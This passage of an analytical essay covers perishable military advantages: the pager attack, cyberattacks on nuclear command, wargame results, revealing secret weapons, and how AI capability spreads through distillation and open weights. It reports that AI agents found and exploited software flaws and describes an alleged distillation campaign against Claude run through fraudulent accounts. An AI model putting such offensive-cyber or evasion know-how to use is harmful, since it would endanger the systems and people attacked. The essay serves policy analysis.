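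Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, explained the timing in a speech in April 2025. He had learned that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning, and he expected the scan to take a day. He said Israel also bombed a scanner and then began its wider campaign in Lebanon three weeks earlier than planned, although the army needed more time to prepare.

American officials had given much the same account at the time. Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) quotes one calling it "a use it or lose it moment". A former Israeli official told Axios that the intelligence services had meant to save the pagers for the opening blow of an all-out war.

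The details are less certain. The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* (2024) dates the discovery to 11 September and the decisive meeting to 16 September. Five days is a long wait if a scan takes only one day. Bob (2024) reported in the Jerusalem Post article *Hezbollah beeper blasts* that a sudden discovery by Hezbollah had not determined the timing. Netanyahu's later statement outweighs that report, which relied on unnamed sources, though he had an interest in appearing decisive.

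Israel was patient until September 2024. *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024) summarizes a television interview in which a former agent said the operation had begun with walkie-talkies ten years earlier. Hezbollah had bought about 15,000 of them since 2015, according to the Times of Israel. When a Hezbollah technician began to suspect that they contained explosives, Israel killed him with a drone and continued to wait.

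Waiting also made the attack larger. JNS's *Mossad chief praises Netanyahu for Hezbollah pager operation* reports Mossad's claim that Hezbollah had ten times as many pagers by the time of the operation as in October 2023, when it began firing on Israel after Hamas's attack. The head of Mossad made the claim in reply to Yoav Gallant, a former defence minister who thought the delay had weakened the operation. In terms of Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, persistence had been high enough to justify waiting for years, then collapsed within days.

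Fear of discovery explains the timing of the attack better than it explains the war. Israel and Hezbollah had been fighting for almost a year, and by August Israeli intelligence chiefs were urging a short campaign. Israel was also much the stronger side even without the pagers, so losing them would have reduced its chances of winning by far less than in the example.

The pagers were supposed to open a larger campaign, so detonating them early gave Israel a reason to start the rest early too, before Hezbollah recovered. *Israel Gambles on All-Out Confrontation with Hezbollah*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the walkie-talkies as a second advantage that Israel had to use or lose, because Hezbollah's security officials had begun to look for other compromised equipment. Israel also moved a paratroop division to its northern border on 18 September.

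### Ukraine, and advantages that governments kept

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disrupted a satellite internet service belonging to the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, by the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists press reports in which American officials blamed the Russian military and a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications".

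Russia's access to Viasat's satellite network was a short-lived advantage, since Viasat was bound to notice the attack and repair the network, but it did not cause the invasion. Russia had spent months gathering troops at the border for unrelated political reasons, and its hackers timed their attack to the army's schedule. If Viasat had secured its network in January, Russia would almost certainly still have invaded.

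Some governments have kept perishable advantages for years without going to war to use them. The NSA did this with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, but the agency was using it to gather intelligence the whole time, so it lost nothing by not starting a war with it.

The American ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s is a better test. It would have been most valuable in a war, when the US Navy could have sunk the submarines before they launched their missiles. Although American officials knew they might lose this advantage, the United States did not attack while it lasted. The Soviet Union also had bombers and land-based missiles, so sinking its submarines would not have prevented devastating retaliation. A war would have harmed the United States far more than any likely fall in its chances of winning one.

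### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

An advantage that could stop every kind of nuclear retaliation would reduce those costs, at least in its holder's view. To use nuclear weapons, leaders need a network that connects them to military commanders, warning satellites and missiles. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that this network increasingly depends on digital technology.

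Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, think people usually exaggerate the danger of cyberwar, but make an exception for a crisis in which one nuclear power has secretly broken into another's command network. A government deters attack by showing its enemies that it can retaliate, but an intruder has to hide because the target would remove the exploit if it knew. The target still believes it can retaliate, while the intruder believes the target can't, so neither backs down. At least one of them might have given way if both had known the same facts.

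The intruder is also short of time. Gartzke and Lindsay, quoted in a study of wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues, call this kind of exploit a "fleeting advantage". To benefit from it, the holder would need to move ordinary forces into position or threaten to use them before the target closed the gap. A secret intrusion could therefore lead to a visible military confrontation.

How much one exploit could achieve depends on the network's design. Schneider (2026) argues that a highly centralized command system is efficient but can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, since an attacker might disable it by hitting a few points. In complicated networks that mix nuclear and other functions, an attacker may interfere with nuclear weapons unintentionally.

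### What players did with a temporary exploit

No government is known to have disabled another's nuclear command in a crisis, so researchers have studied simulated crises. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a country disputing a border region with an equally powerful, nuclear-armed neighbour.

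The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third group was in both positions, and the control group was in neither. According to the briefing, the exploit had "a high probability of success", but nobody knew how long the access would last.

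Each team then planned its response to two situations. In the first, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising in the border region and sent in security forces. In the second, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first situation. The other results differed considerably:

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first situation | Used the exploit, first situation | Used the exploit, second situation | Used nuclear weapons, second situation |
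|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a weakness of its own | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness of its own | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |

Roughly nine teams (9%) used nuclear weapons in the second situation, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference and half the teams had one, the chance of this would be 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500. The difference between 21% and 11% is only a few teams and could easily be luck.

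Exploits also encouraged other attacks. In the second situation, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use a cyberattack on its command network alone, and 19 planned to combine the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes. Only four planned to use other means alone. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's concern that an exploit would lead to the use of ordinary forces as well.

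Teams that knew of a weakness in their own network were not quicker to attack, although Schelling's spiral suggests they would be. Among players whose team had a weakness but no exploit, 60% said in the first situation that the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the second. Some teams, however, made plans that increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war. They planned to automate nuclear launches or let lower-ranking commanders order them, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team told these commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had attacked only the command network.

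The wargame provides less evidence on whether a closing window causes war. Every exploit was temporary, so there was no comparison group with a lasting one. Players most often said they used theirs to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack, a reason that would apply equally to a permanent exploit. In the second situation, the neighbour had already invaded, so the results show how an exploit might make a war worse rather than how it might start one.

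Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than a real one was likely to be, reasoning that if it had no effect, a weaker one would not either. It did have an effect, but the percentages are a poor guide to what a real government would do with a less reliable tool. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit still added one to their plans for the second situation, so the teams' confidence in exploits did not come only from the briefing.

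### More advantages, with shorter lives

AI could give governments many more advantages that they have to use quickly. Besides finding flaws in software and cryptography, AI models might in time help a navy locate submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. That advantage would last only until the other side learned of it and changed its patrols.

A larger supply of advantages does not necessarily make attack more attractive, because a government that can keep finding new ones has little reason to fight over any one of them. In the earlier example, a government attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.75 to 0.50. If AI gives it an 80% chance of finding an equally good replacement in time, its expected chance of winning later is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. That is a fall of 0.05, far below the 0.20 needed to justify war.

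The danger returns if the government expects to lose its whole lead in AI. Its rival might be about to train an equally good model, or defenders might be about to get one that finds most of the flaws the government has been saving. Many of its advantages would then expire at once, with nothing to replace them. The rival also has a reason to attack, before the leader pulls further ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to warn that war could break out before one state develops AI far more capable than people.

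The shorter the advantage lasts, the harder it is for the rival to persuade the holder not to attack. When the advantage lasted a year, the rival could offer up to a year's benefits from the territory, and the holder's chances had to fall by more than 0.24 before attacking was certain to be the better choice. If the advantage lasts only a month, the rival can offer just a month's benefits before the holder's position weakens, so a fall of slightly more than 0.20 is enough.

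But an advantage may expire before its holder is ready to use it. Israel's army needed more time in September 2024, even though it had planned the campaign and was already fighting Hezbollah. A country that needs three months to prepare an invasion can't base one on an exploit that will last a month. Very short-lived advantages are therefore most likely to affect wars that have already begun, or crises in which armies are already mobilized. They also give governments a reason to keep more forces ready to attack at short notice, which their neighbours may find threatening.

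Governments will probably know less about what their rivals have, since an AI model can search for flaws without the large staff this once required. A government might then always suspect that someone could disable its weapons. In the wargames, most players who were told of such a weakness became more cautious, but they were responding to a specific warning in a three-hour game. Years of suspicion could have a different effect, especially if they led governments to automate nuclear launches.

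There is little direct evidence of how leaders respond to a rival's AI. In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes crisis simulations it held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. However, AI was much less capable in 2023, and the simulations concerned its general use across a rival's military and intelligence agencies, not a particular weapon that was about to stop working.

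### Reasons to hold back

A government can rarely be sure that a secret tool will work, because testing it on the target might reveal it. In the example where the advantage raises the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.75, let q be the probability that the tool works. The chance of winning now is 0.50 + 0.25q, which exceeds the later chance by more than 0.20 only if q is above 0.8. A government that is 70% confident in its exploit should therefore not attack, even though the exploit will probably work and will soon be gone.

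The required confidence is much higher against a nuclear power. If failure would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, attacking is worthwhile only if q is more than a hundred times 1 − q, so the holder must be over 99% sure. The Munk School's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* summarizes Lindsay's view that the difficulty of getting remote access to a nuclear command network and secretly controlling it "cannot be overstated". The country attacked may also be able to send orders through channels the intruder never found.

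Large nuclear forces provide further protection if their weapons do not all depend on the same system. If a country has 200 weapons and an attacker has a 95% chance of stopping each one independently, about ten will still get through. The chance of stopping all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. But if a single command centre controls all the weapons, one exploit with a 95% chance of working might stop every one of them, which is why Schneider's argument about centralized networks matters. A country can therefore make itself safer without knowing what its rivals have. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading nuclear command over more sites, with more connections between them, so that attackers will be less confident of disabling it.

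These calculations restrain only leaders who recognize how uncertain they are. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists overconfident decision-makers and AI advisers that make things up among the possible dangers of new technology, though it also predicts that some technologies will make crises more stable. A government might use the same AI model to help find an exploit and to estimate whether it would work. If the model put the odds of success at 99% when they were really 90%, the government could believe that a nuclear attack was nearly safe while facing a one in ten chance of retaliation.

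## Can a secret capability deter anyone?

To deter an attack, a government has to convince its opponent that attacking would do it more harm than good. A weapon can't help with this if the opponent has never heard of it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr to launch nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead but, as Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* (2020), did not disclose it for some time. Until that disclosure, Perimetr could not discourage an attack, even though it could launch retaliation for one.

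The Soviets could have announced Perimetr at any time, because it would still have worked after the announcement. The holder of a clandestine capability has a harder choice. Green and Long give the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch with cyberattacks and electronic interference. If the United States says nothing, North Korea has no reason to doubt its missiles. If the United States claims it can disable them, North Korea may think the claim is a bluff. If the United States proves the claim, North Korean engineers can find the weakness and fix it.

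### Strength that cannot be proved

The same problem can prevent a settlement. Suppose again that two governments dispute a territory worth 1 and that war would cost each of them 0.10. A secret advantage gives one side a 0.75 chance of winning, but its rival believes the chance is 0.50. The holder will accept no less than 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 of the territory, while the rival will concede no more than 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. They can't agree, although giving the holder any share between 0.65 and 0.85 would leave both better off than a war.

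The holder could reveal its advantage to get a better offer. Let r be the probability that the rival then manages to counter it. The holder's chance of winning falls to 0.75 − 0.25r, and if the two sides share the savings from avoiding war equally, that is also the share of territory it receives. This is better than fighting with the secret intact only if

0.75 − 0.25r > 0.65, or r < 0.4.

If the rival is more likely than that to find a counter, the holder does better by keeping the capability secret and fighting. Unlike the commitment problem, this obstacle would remain even if each side could trust the other to keep its promises.

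Slantchev shows in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong government may also hide its strength, even if that means getting a worse offer, because it can gain from surprise if negotiations fail. Its opponent therefore can't safely treat silence as a sign of weakness.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that leaders have often found ways to prove their strength without giving up much. In 1887, for instance, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations. The treaty still bound Austria after the ambassador had read it, so the example is less helpful to a government whose advantage depends on the other side not knowing about it.

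### When revealing makes sense

Green and Long think governments can sometimes gain by revealing a clandestine capability, mainly in long peacetime rivalries. In a major war, a government will simply use what it has. In a crisis, revealing the capability may frighten the opponent into backing down, but the opponent can then repair its weakness and return to the dispute. In International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long estimated that this might gain the government only a couple of years. In peacetime, a revelation can influence what the rival builds, and that effect may last.

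Whether revealing is worthwhile then depends on how easily the holder could replace the capability and how well the opponent could respond:

| | Opponent could fix the weakness quickly | Fixing it would be slow or costly |
|---|---|---|
| Holder has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on how long the fix would take |
| Holder has other ways to do the same job | Depends on how good the substitutes are | Reveal |

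Green and Long place a programme called CANOPY WING at the "conceal" end. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed it in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. It would have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could fairly easily have repaired the weaknesses it relied on, and may have done so by the mid-1980s.

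The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption. Their air defence forces were also powerful enough to resist an overhaul. This case fits the theory, though the administration wanted to embarrass the Soviet government rather than deter it.

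### Submarines the Soviets thought were hidden

Green and Long's main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. Networks of underwater microphones detected the submarines as they left port, which let American attack submarines find and follow them. In an earlier article, Long and Green argue that scholars have underestimated how well this worked.

In the 1960s, the United States kept secret its success at tracking Soviet submarines. Officials feared that the Soviets could easily counter the tracking, and they had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war. After the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, exposed the tracking, the Soviets developed longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay near home, where other Soviet forces could protect them.

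By the 1980s the US Navy had regained some of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and its leaders began to discuss this openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if the Soviets knew why they needed them. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial strength and convince them that they could not match it.

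The theory predicts this change from secrecy to openness, but American officials may have revealed less in the 1980s than this account suggests. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concludes that official statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that the submarines were targets. Those statements revealed the US Navy's intentions to the Soviets, but not how well it could carry them out.

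Showing that openness affected Soviet decisions is also harder than explaining why American officials chose it. Long considers it "fairly effective", but the Soviets had already begun keeping their submarines near home because of the spy ring. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that longer-range missiles allowed the Soviets to follow a longstanding preference for defence. Newer Soviet submarines also became quieter during the 1980s, so the obstacle facing the Soviets was easier to overcome than the Americans had hoped. Historians would need Soviet records to show that the testimony changed Soviet plans.

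Long acknowledges that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to include the risk of a leak in their theory. The Walker case suggests that this omission matters a great deal. A government that expects to lose a secret soon gives up less by revealing it, just as the holder of an exploit with low persistence gives up less by using it early.

### Showing what a weapon does but hiding how

With stealth aircraft, the United States revealed part of a capability while protecting the rest. Their shape and materials make these aircraft hard to see on radar. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980, but the Pentagon did not unveil the F-117, a small attack aircraft, until November 1988, five years after it entered service. The Pentagon showed the larger B-2 bomber twelve days later.

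The United States had good reason to expect a slow Soviet response. According to Mahnken, Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985. A US intelligence estimate in 1985 concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Green and Long write that the Pentagon apparently fed the Soviets misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA thought that what the Soviets knew about stealth had helped them anticipate the threat, but it saw no evidence of a system that could counter it.

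Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviets increased their air defence budget by 8% a year. This may have left them less money for attacking the West, but the Pentagon had not yet shown them the aircraft. They were also preparing for the B-1, a bomber that the United States had developed openly. The spending is therefore weak evidence for the value of unveiling the F-117, and it doesn't show that the Soviets were less willing to fight.

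Domestic politics also influenced the timing. Brown's announcement came during an election campaign and helped answer criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of using the secret for political gain, waited until just after the 1988 election to show the F-117.

Secrecy had its own drawbacks. It added perhaps 10–15% to the price of the B-2. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger kept the F-117 out of an attack on Libya because he didn't want to reveal it. Holmes warns that forces that cannot practise with a secret weapon may use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of an early machine gun that France developed in such secrecy in the 1860s that its soldiers had little chance to learn how to use it. The gun made almost no difference in the war against Prussia in 1870.

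Holmes also criticizes Green and Long for using "capability" to mean both a weapon and what it allows a military to do. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how its missile finds them. Hiding the method works if the opponent needs the technical details to respond. That secrecy wouldn't have protected Ultra, because the Germans could have replaced Enigma without knowing how Bletchley Park had broken it.

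Governments can also exaggerate their capabilities. In the early 1980s the United States tested an interceptor against ballistic missiles and secretly planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosives but made the target easier to detect, and the interceptor hit it. Officials ended the deception partly because discovery would have damaged the Soviets' belief in American technology. An opponent who knows about such deceptions has reason to doubt genuine demonstrations too.

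### The risk of imitation

In *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that a revealed technology will spread. A rival that learns what is possible may build its own version, even if it has no countermeasure to the original. For example, the openly developed B-1 bomber influenced the design of the Soviet Tu-160, which resembled it.

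Green and Long's theory could include imitation as another way for a rival to respond to a revealed capability. The US Navy could risk discussing submarine tracking partly because copying it required microphone networks, quiet submarines and years of practice. A government should be more careful about revealing a technique that a small team could reproduce once it knew the technique existed.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

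Jensen (2024) is more optimistic about revealing weapons during a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, he uses a formal model developed at CSIS to identify three situations in which it can make sense. First, a much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of sending ships or aircraft, if its rival notices and revises its estimate of the balance. Second, when the two sides are about equal, a defender can reveal a weapon to make a reckless rival reconsider, but it needs to understand the rival's leaders and domestic politics. Third, a state whose forces have performed badly in another war can reveal a weapon to restore its reputation. Jensen expects Russia to do this because of its setbacks in Ukraine.

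Jensen's disagreement with Green and Long is partly about the type of weapon. His examples include hypersonic missiles, which still work after a rival has seen them. Green and Long's objection is stronger for a perishable advantage, since the rival could back down, fix the weakness and try again. Revealing such an advantage in a crisis would make more sense if the holder could get something lasting in return, such as a withdrawal that would be hard to reverse. Jensen illustrates his argument mostly with hypothetical confrontations over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so the argument is better evidence of what leaders might gain than of what they do.

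### Exploits, ciphers and AI

A single zero-day is a poor deterrent because the software's maker can usually patch the flaw soon after learning of it. ClearanceJobs (2013) describes a RAND report on how governments might advertise their hacking abilities, for instance by breaking into a system and leaving a "calling card". The card proves that the intruder got in once, but the victim may close the gap before the next crisis.

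Even a believable cyber threat may not deter much. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, argues that leaders tempted to attack tend to be optimists, who can tell themselves that a cyberattack on them will fail or that they will recover quickly. An air raid is harder for them to dismiss. Threatening a cyberattack could weaken deterrence if the opponent concludes that it no longer has to fear anything worse. Libicki also notes that the United States never took credit for Stuxnet, which it might have done if it had wanted the worm to deter others.

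A cipher break is usually even less suitable for deterrence. The holder may have no other way to get the same intelligence, and the target can respond by changing its cipher. Reading messages also doesn't hurt the target until someone acts on them. A holder with an archive of embarrassing messages could still use it for blackmail after the target changed its cipher, but would lose access to new messages.

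An AI system that keeps finding new exploits might deter where a single exploit can't. This is an inference from Green and Long's theory, which they did not apply to such systems. The holder could demonstrate the system by giving up one exploit and keep the ability to find more. In the territorial example, let m be the chance that it finds an equally good replacement in time. After the demonstration, its chance of winning is

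0.75 − 0.25r(1 − m).

If the rival has a 0.9 chance of fixing the flaw and the holder has no replacement, this value is about 0.53, and the holder would do better to keep its secret. If m is 0.8, the value is about 0.71, which is better than the 0.65 from fighting, so the holder would do better to reveal the exploit even though it will almost certainly lose it.

The rival still has to believe that replacements will come. Demonstrating one exploit is weak evidence, because it might be the holder's last. A better test would let the rival choose the programs. Suppose a government has no such AI system but has stockpiled exploits for a tenth of the programs on a long list. If the rival picks three at random, the chance that the stockpile covers all three is about one in 1,000. A government that produced working exploits for all three within a week would probably have a way of finding more. It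 could then report the flaws to the programs' makers, which would make other users safer too.

Success with three commercial programs would not prove that the holder could break into a guarded military network. Libicki points out that even attackers can't fully know what they can do to a particular target until they have penetrated it. The rival might also use its own AI to find and fix flaws in that network, which would lower m. And the demonstration would show the rival that such a system was worth building or stealing.

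## How fast do AI advantages leak to rivals?

An AI model that keeps finding new flaws gives its developer an advantage that no single patch can end. The advantage shrinks when a rival gets a similar model, which can happen in at least five ways. The rival can learn from the model's public use that something is possible, train its own model on the first model's answers, copy published methods or hire staff who know unpublished ones, steal the model, or make the same progress independently.

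Most of what a model can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let customers send requests over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

### Hints, methods, staff and theft

Rivals can learn from a public release which approach to pursue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the first four-minute mile, which showed other runners that the feat was possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months of o1's release, sometimes using several times less computing power. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts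 the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it.

Laboratories also read each other's papers, and researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much more than leaders, because ideas and people move in both directions. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A laboratory that learns a method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months.

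Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole ability at once. Outsiders know little about how often this happens, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet, as Buckeye did with the NSA's tools. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and the stolen copy would not improve when the original developer trained a better model.

Independent progress is hard to distinguish from copying, because both leave a rival able to do the same things. A laboratory can lose its exclusive advantage even if nothing leaks, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate cryptographic findings suggest.

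### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Suppose a lab wants its student to get better at fixing programs. It collects thousands of broken programs and asks the teacher to fix each one and explain its reasoning. It then runs the repaired programs, throws away those that still fail, and trains the student on the rest.

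During training, the student receives a request and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training software then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. If the student gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability of writing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. If training raises these to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95, the probability of writing all three rises to about 0.53. After many such adjustments, the student also answers new requests more like the teacher.

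The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

How much ability transfers depends on the subject and the size of the student. Epoch AI gives results for students of several sizes that learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1:

| Model | Weights in use at a time | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder ones) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
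|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of R1's ability on the easier problems but learned little science. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, the science test, because each question has four possible answers.

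Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and their developers may have tuned them to popular tests. For long tasks, a student model usually has to learn by its own trial and error, in practice environments that its developer must build. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a laboratory come close to the teacher's general ability with several times less computing power, and that the reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. Finding software flaws is a narrow skill, but searching a large program is also a long task, so distillation may give a rival only part of the ability it needs.

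### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers who replaced accounts as fast as Anthropic closed them. One reseller network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

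DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so copying can begin almost as soon as a model is on sale.

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, and notes that about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only about 1.2 billion tokens if they were equally long. MiniMax could have gained a good deal from what it collected, but DeepSeek's exchanges can't explain much of its progress.

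Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems. It described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It also had an interest in the conclusion, since it supports American export controls on chips and argued that Chinese progress depended heavily on copying. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and Anthropic objected to competitors distilling its models without permission.

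Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. This helps because a distiller can spread its requests over several companies, none of which sees the whole pattern. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, by November American laboratories and the US government were trying to stop distillation, chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad at the same time.

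### How many months behind?

Most estimates of a rival's lag measure how long ago a closed model first reached the rival's current score. By this measure, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

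The answer also depends on the benchmark, the set of tasks used for testing. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report when it released V4 Pro, the model appeared about two months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, included tasks that were not public and estimated a lag of eight months. Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and choose which results to publish.

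CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute did the same in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its results on several subjects. Their estimates range widely:

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
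| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's general tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's general tests | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber tests | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's simulated network attacks | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
| Best in early 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 |
| Best in September 2026 | Epoch AI's furniture assembly test | 7 |

CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber skills than in general ability, while Epoch AI found a longer one. The category "cyber skills" is itself too broad. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 did better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but worse than both at turning flaws into exploits.

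A model that lags by only months can still be much less capable. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had roughly 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. A government saving flaws it found with such a model has about the same time before rivals can search with a similar one. It may have longer if the model was private at first, because all these estimates start from public releases. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that, the company was ahead for seven months.

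### Kimi K3

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and TechInformed reports that the company later published the weights under a licence that lets people modify the model. *Open Model Offensive Cyber*, by Chaos Labs, reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou ran 32 copies of Kimi K3 as agents against Redis, a widely used database program. In less than two hours they found several new flaws and wrote exploits for them. Shou published exploits for four versions, including the latest.

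Tests by the British and American governments suggest that only part of the closed models' hacking ability had spread. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. On average, those models were able to run code of their own choosing, the most serious result, on 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

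Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports mixed results too. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had managed by the end of 2025. But it had no confirmed success in Irregular's open-ended research on real targets. Browsers are among the best-defended programs, so the ability to attack ordinary software may have spread sooner than the ability to attack the hardest targets.

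Kimi K3 was also unreliable. In the governments' simulation of an attack on a company's network, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. An attacker can partly make up for this by trying again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so repeated attempts need not be expensive. But the simulation had no defenders, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt.

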